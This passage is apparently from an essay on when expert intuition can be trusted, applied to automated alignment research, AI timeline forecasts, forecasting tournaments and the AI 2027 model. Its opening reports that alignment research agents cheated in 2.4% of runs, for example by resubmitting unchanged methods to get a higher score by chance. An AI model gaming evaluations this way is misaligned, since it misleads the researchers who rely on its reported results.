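Even this feedback could mislead. Agents that worked on a single benchmark found methods that did not carry over to other tests, so Chen and colleagues used several benchmarks at once. They also excluded the 2.4% of 1,601 runs in which they detected cheating, such as resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance.

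Before the agents began, people had made the strategic choices of which kinds of misbehaviour to study and which tests to use. The agents' success doesn't show that these were the right problems, or that solutions for small models will help with much more capable ones. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that alignment research includes important tasks on which it is hard to tell good work from bad. Both the agents and the people checking their work could miss mistakes in these tasks and become wrongly confident that a system was safe.

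Zhong and colleagues tried to measure choices of research direction more broadly. They gave AI agents the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals, and compared them with what researchers in those areas published in 2026. The agents' proposals matched the ideas in the new papers only 18% as well as the papers matched one another. The test measures whether agents choose what a research community chooses, so agents score as well for following a fashion as for finding a good problem.

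Zhong and colleagues wanted to know whether the agents had spotted opportunities that people missed, so they asked experts to review the agents' proposals and human papers without telling them which were which. The experts rated proposals that resembled no human paper lowest. Those proposals may well have been worse, but reviewers who share a community's taste could also have undervalued ideas the community had overlooked.

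## Whether expert predictions about AI meet the conditions

Someone who predicts human-level AI in thirty years may have to wait thirty years for the result and won't get many more tries, so they have little chance to learn from experience. Forecasting still seems easier to learn from than choosing between research proposals, because a dated prediction eventually proves right or wrong, while a preference between two proposals may never do so.

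Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, made this a reason to distrust AI timelines, predictions of the date by which AI will reach a stated level of ability. They cite Kahneman and Klein's 2009 paper by name. From that paper and Shanteau's work on professions they drew up a list of the properties that help or hinder experts:

| Experts tend to do well when | Experts tend to do badly when |
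|---|---|
| what they observe stays the same | what they observe changes |
| they judge things | they judge behaviour |
| they agree about what they are observing | they disagree about it |
| the problem is more predictable | the problem is less predictable |
| people expect some errors | people expect few errors |
| the task repeats | the task is unique |
| they get feedback | they get no feedback |
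| objective analysis is possible | only subjective analysis is possible |
| the problem breaks into parts | the problem doesn't break into parts |
| decision aids are common | decision aids are rare |

Armstrong and Sotala found that only one entry clearly favours AI timelines: everyone expects some timelines to be wrong. Most of the other entries count against them. For example, the first human-level AI will arrive only once, and the technology keeps changing while people try to predict it. Armstrong and Sotala were unsure how to apply some entries, and wondered whether a forecast about human-level AI concerns a thing or a behaviour.

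The lack of feedback is the most serious problem, because good feedback can make up for some of the others, as it does for meteorologists, whose subject changes constantly. Nobody has watched human-level AI arrive before. A forecaster who predicted it for the year 2000 found out only once that he was wrong, and he couldn't tell from the missed date which of his reasons were mistaken.

### The mislabelled column

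Armstrong and Sotala also used a set of 257 predictions about AI that two collaborators had collected from the literature, 95 of which gave a timeline. Armstrong reduced each timeline to a single year, using the midpoint of any range. Predictions often differed by fifty years. Of 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%). Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from non-expert ones.

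They added that 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the failed predictions had to come from people who expected AI fairly soon. A prediction made in 1990 that AI would arrive in 2050, for example, couldn't have failed by 2012.

The comparison between experts and non-experts was based on a spreadsheet error. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, noticed that the published data had no column showing who was an expert. Grace (2016) explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the column with 62 entries recorded how people had arrived at their predictions. Its label, "expert authority", seems to have covered experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on experts. Experts who offered a model or an argument went into the other group. Five people, including the roboticist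 Rodney Brooks and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed they had made a mistake.

Armstrong then broke the predictions down by occupation. Among predictions from people working specifically on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, 54% put its arrival 10 to 25 years away. The figure was 27% for other AI researchers, 47% for futurists and 13% for everyone else. The numbers in each group are small, but the groups seem to differ. People who expect AGI soon have more reason to work on it, so the difference doesn't show that the specialists are more accurate.

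So the claim that experts predict just like amateurs no longer has support. The argument from the nature of the task still holds, because it didn't depend on the spreadsheet. The predicted dates also still vary widely. Predictions fifty years apart can't both be right, so many of these people must have been wrong, regardless of which of them were experts.

### Inferring unpredictability from failure

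Missing feedback explains why forecasters might not have learned anything, but one would have to know that AI progress is a low-validity environment to conclude that there was nothing to learn.

Kahneman and Klein drew that conclusion about long-range political forecasting from Tetlock's study, published in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. Over about two decades, Tetlock gathered tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on political and economic affairs for a living. On average, their forecasts were little better than chance and worse than simple rules that extrapolated recent trends.

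This reasoning risks being circular. If the experts' failure is the evidence that the environment has no validity, the lack of validity isn't an independent reason to expect experts to fail. An independent reason needs evidence other than the same experts' scores. Tetlock's study contains some, but it suggests the environment had some validity. If a simple rule beat the experts, the events had some regularity that the experts weren't using.

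Between 2011 and 2015, Tetlock and his colleagues recruited thousands of volunteers for a forecasting contest sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Most of the questions resolved within a year, and the participants saw their scores. The best of them, whom Tetlock called superforecasters, mostly stayed well ahead of the others the following year, unlike Kahneman's wealth advisers. World politics therefore offers usable cues to someone forecasting a few months ahead.

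Politics may offer very few valid cues to someone forecasting twenty years ahead, because small accidents have time to accumulate and the forecast has to get each turning point right. Politics and AI are both too broad to have a single level of validity. Nobody can yet run Tetlock's test on forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive, because there is no arrival date to score them against. The case for distrusting these forecasts has to rest on the missing feedback. Claiming that the date is unpredictable in principle would go too far.

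### Forecasts that have come due

Some shorter-range forecasts about AI have been scored. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 superforecasters and experts in various fields about threats to humanity, and 38 of its 172 questions have now resolved. Four of those concerned AI's performance on tests. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes of those four an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. The biggest surprise was AI's gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%.

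This is weak evidence that expertise helped, because there were only four questions and one surge in the ability of language models could have upset the forecasts on all of them. The experts may also have been optimistic about technology in general. In the same tournament, experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both areas, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on carbon capture. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

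Both groups easily outscored a sample of the educated public, but the typical participant did not beat a formula that continued the current trend. The Institute attributes this partly to questions about rare events and slow-moving quantities, which such a formula predicts well. As with Tetlock's experts, the result suggests that cues were available but people used them poorly.

The accuracy of AI forecasts can be uneven even one year out. An AI Digest survey asked 421 people, mostly early in their careers and worried about AI, to forecast developments in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, their median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. On a test of cybersecurity skills, they forecast 62% and the result was 82%. They also expected three leading AI companies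 to reach a combined annual revenue of $16 billion, about half the actual $30.4 billion. Expertise seems to be fractionated within AI forecasting, as well as between AI forecasting and other work.

Forecasters with good records can keep demonstrating their skill on questions like these, but AI systems now compete with them. FutureEval, a contest run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, compares AI systems with professional forecasters chosen for their past accuracy. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the ten professionals beat the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question, a lead that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the lead was 20 points. On a yes-or-no question whose answer is yes, 20 points is the difference between saying 50% and saying 41%, while 0.26 points is the difference between 50% and 49.9%.

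Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes a round of a forecasting contest in which all the questions, on subjects ranging from elections to the price of petrol, resolved within about five months. The contest is good evidence of skill at forecasting over that period, but it has no bearing on whether the same people or AI systems can predict when AI will match human experts.

### Forecasts that have not

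The tournament's participants also estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median expert said 6% and the median superforecaster 1%, counting all causes. For extinction caused by AI, the figures were 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-range accuracy and their views on long-range risks, so the questions that have resolved give little reason to favor either group's estimates. In the AI Digest's survey, too, people who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 scored about the same as people who expected it later.

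Some people may be skilled at distant forecasts, but these results show that a good record on near ones hasn't yet helped to identify them. A LessWrong commenter who thinks superforecasters' views on AI should carry almost no weight insists that a track record must come from the domain in question. Another replied that AI's long-run effects depend on regulation, adoption speed and technical progress, and that nobody has a record in all three. Both points seem right, and together they mean that outsiders have no established authority to consult.

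Experts and superforecasters are much closer together on when AGI will arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 in which the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on nearly all the non-physical tasks of every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

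The dates are easy to misread for two reasons. First, they are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Without that condition, the date by which the experts give AGI a 50% chance of arriving would be somewhere in the later 2050s, judging by the rest of their answers. Second, the question asked when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, so a panelist who expects colleagues to be slow to admit it should name a later date than the one on which he expects AGI to arrive. The Institute had already revised its account of an earlier question in the same panel after readers of *Introducing LEAP* objected to its description of a prediction about other people's judgments.

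Even if the question had been worded plainly, the match between 2047 and 2050 wouldn't be evidence of accuracy. The two groups read many of the same arguments and look at the same trends, and neither has had feedback on a question of this kind.

### Guesses inside a model

Armstrong and Sotala thought forecasters could improve on intuition by breaking the question into parts, building explicit models, and making interim predictions that would test their judgment. AI 2027 does all three. It is a detailed scenario, published in April 2025, in which AI systems take over the work of AI research and soon surpass humans. In December 2025 its authors added a note to their timelines forecast saying that it relied substantially on intuitive judgment, which they considered unavoidable because there wasn't enough evidence to settle the matter by extrapolation.

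One critic made Kahneman and Klein's argument without mentioning them, replying that feedback has not honed such intuitions. The critic argued that even if superforecasters can put intuitive numbers on elections and wars, that doesn't show that people can do so for an unprecedented event years away, especially when informed people still disagree about it.

The critic proposed that a forecaster who can't explain why a quantity should be 40 rather than 50 carry the whole range through the calculation instead of choosing one number. The critic was still willing to trust some intuitions, such as a feeling that 2060 is too late a central estimate for AGI. A defender of the project agreed that nobody can estimate the numbers precisely, but valued the model for making the reasoning behind the forecast visible. The remaining dispute is mainly about whether publishing a single best guess gives a false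 impression of knowledge.

The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shows how much the guesses matter. It forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The simplest version of the model has three inputs. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author, estimates that AI now makes engineers twice as fast, that the gain over unaided work doubles every 5 months, and that the automated coder corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up.

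The gain is the speed-up minus one, so it has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Raising the final speed-up from 20 to 32, the figure in the group's fuller model, adds less than 4 months. The present speed-up matters far more. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated it at between 1.04 and 1.2 in one study, but thought this too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic staff put it at 4 in a survey. The automated coder is 33 months away if the present speed-up is 1.2, and 13 months away if it is 4.

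Decomposing the forecast shows that the disagreement about the future is partly about the present, and better measurement could narrow that part. But Kokotajlo had to use judgment to weigh the conflicting evidence. He chose a doubling time of 5 months, longer than the survey data suggested, partly in deference to two colleagues whose "subjective sense" was that progress was slower. The assumption that the gain will keep doubling at a steady rate is also a judgment, and measuring today's engineers cannot confirm it.

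Kokotajlo grew somewhat more confident when three versions of the model, based on coding speed, company revenue and the length of tasks AI can complete, gave nearly the same date. The agreement would mean more if different people had supplied the inputs for each version, but he chose them all. He didn't calculate the results beforehand, but the authors acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured numbers that fitted their existing views. Kahneman and Klein warned against trusting this kind of coherence.

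Forecasters also use judgment after the model has run. Eli Lifland, another author, moves his forecast later to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model. A third author felt that the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 was too high and reduced it to 60%. These corrections may be sensible, but they turn the output of an explicit model back into an expert's opinion.

### Taste as an input

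The model's inputs also include numbers for research taste. One is how much better the best researchers' taste is than a median researcher's, and the authors' estimates range from 4 to 4.35. Another is how quickly AI systems' taste improves, with estimates from 2.3 to 3. These numbers affect how fast AI research speeds up once AI systems do more of it.

Yet it is hard to tell, even from a career's worth of projects, whether a researcher has good strategic taste, let alone whether that taste is four times as valuable as a colleague's. The forecasters have to rely on intuition to judge how valuable researchers' intuitions are, and neither group has had much feedback.

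Lifland raised his first estimate from 3.7 to 4 and his second from 2.1 to 2.3 because of a forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research. In the preliminary results, Claude Opus 5 did as well as human experts on research-taste tasks whose answers evaluators can verify. The same model did no better than guessing at safety researchers' preferences in Baig and colleagues' test. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the tests measure different things that are both called taste. But tasks with verifiable answers are closest to tactical taste, and nobody has tested whether forecasters can use them to predict how well AI will choose research directions.

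### Interim predictions and the problem of insight

Interim predictions do provide feedback, and AI 2027 made many. The forecasters now judge that events are moving at 70–90% of the pace they described, depending on which measures they include and how they combine them. They count their prediction about the automation of coding in early 2026 as a success, and they admit that they overestimated how much public attention AI would attract and how far China's government would consolidate its AI projects. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) records that Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their AGI dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. Both are clearly responding to events, but only AGI's arrival could show whether each revision was an improvement.

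A scenario can also be right about its early stages and wrong about its end. If coding speeds up on schedule, that is stronger evidence for the forecast of an automated coder than for the claim that such a system will soon lead to one that surpasses all human experts. The forecasters have also made the later dates harder to score by assuming that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. If governments slow it down and the dates pass, the forecasters won't necessarily have been wrong.

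The hardest assumption to test may be that no unforeseen idea is needed. Armstrong and Sotala distinguished "grind", progress through steady work and money, from insight. They argued that people can predict grind fairly well, but that a forecaster who extrapolates it has to show that grind is enough. Their example of a problem that requires insight was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Mathematicians seldom tried to predict when someone would prove it, and Armstrong and Sotala took its age as a hint that a proof probably wasn't close.

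The proof came in November 2026. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge found it while working with Anthropic's AI model Claude, and published it as 17 million lines of code that a computer can check. The next day, independent mathematicians used several proof-checking programs to confirm that every step was valid.

The hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of these problems, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. The experts were right to think this more likely than not, but 60% by 2040 is only about 6% a year if spread evenly, and AI took roughly one year. The forecasters now have a clear result to learn from, but it is hard to know what lesson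 to draw. Trial and error by AI may be about to replace insight across the sciences, or only in fields like mathematics, where a machine can check at once whether an attempt has worked.
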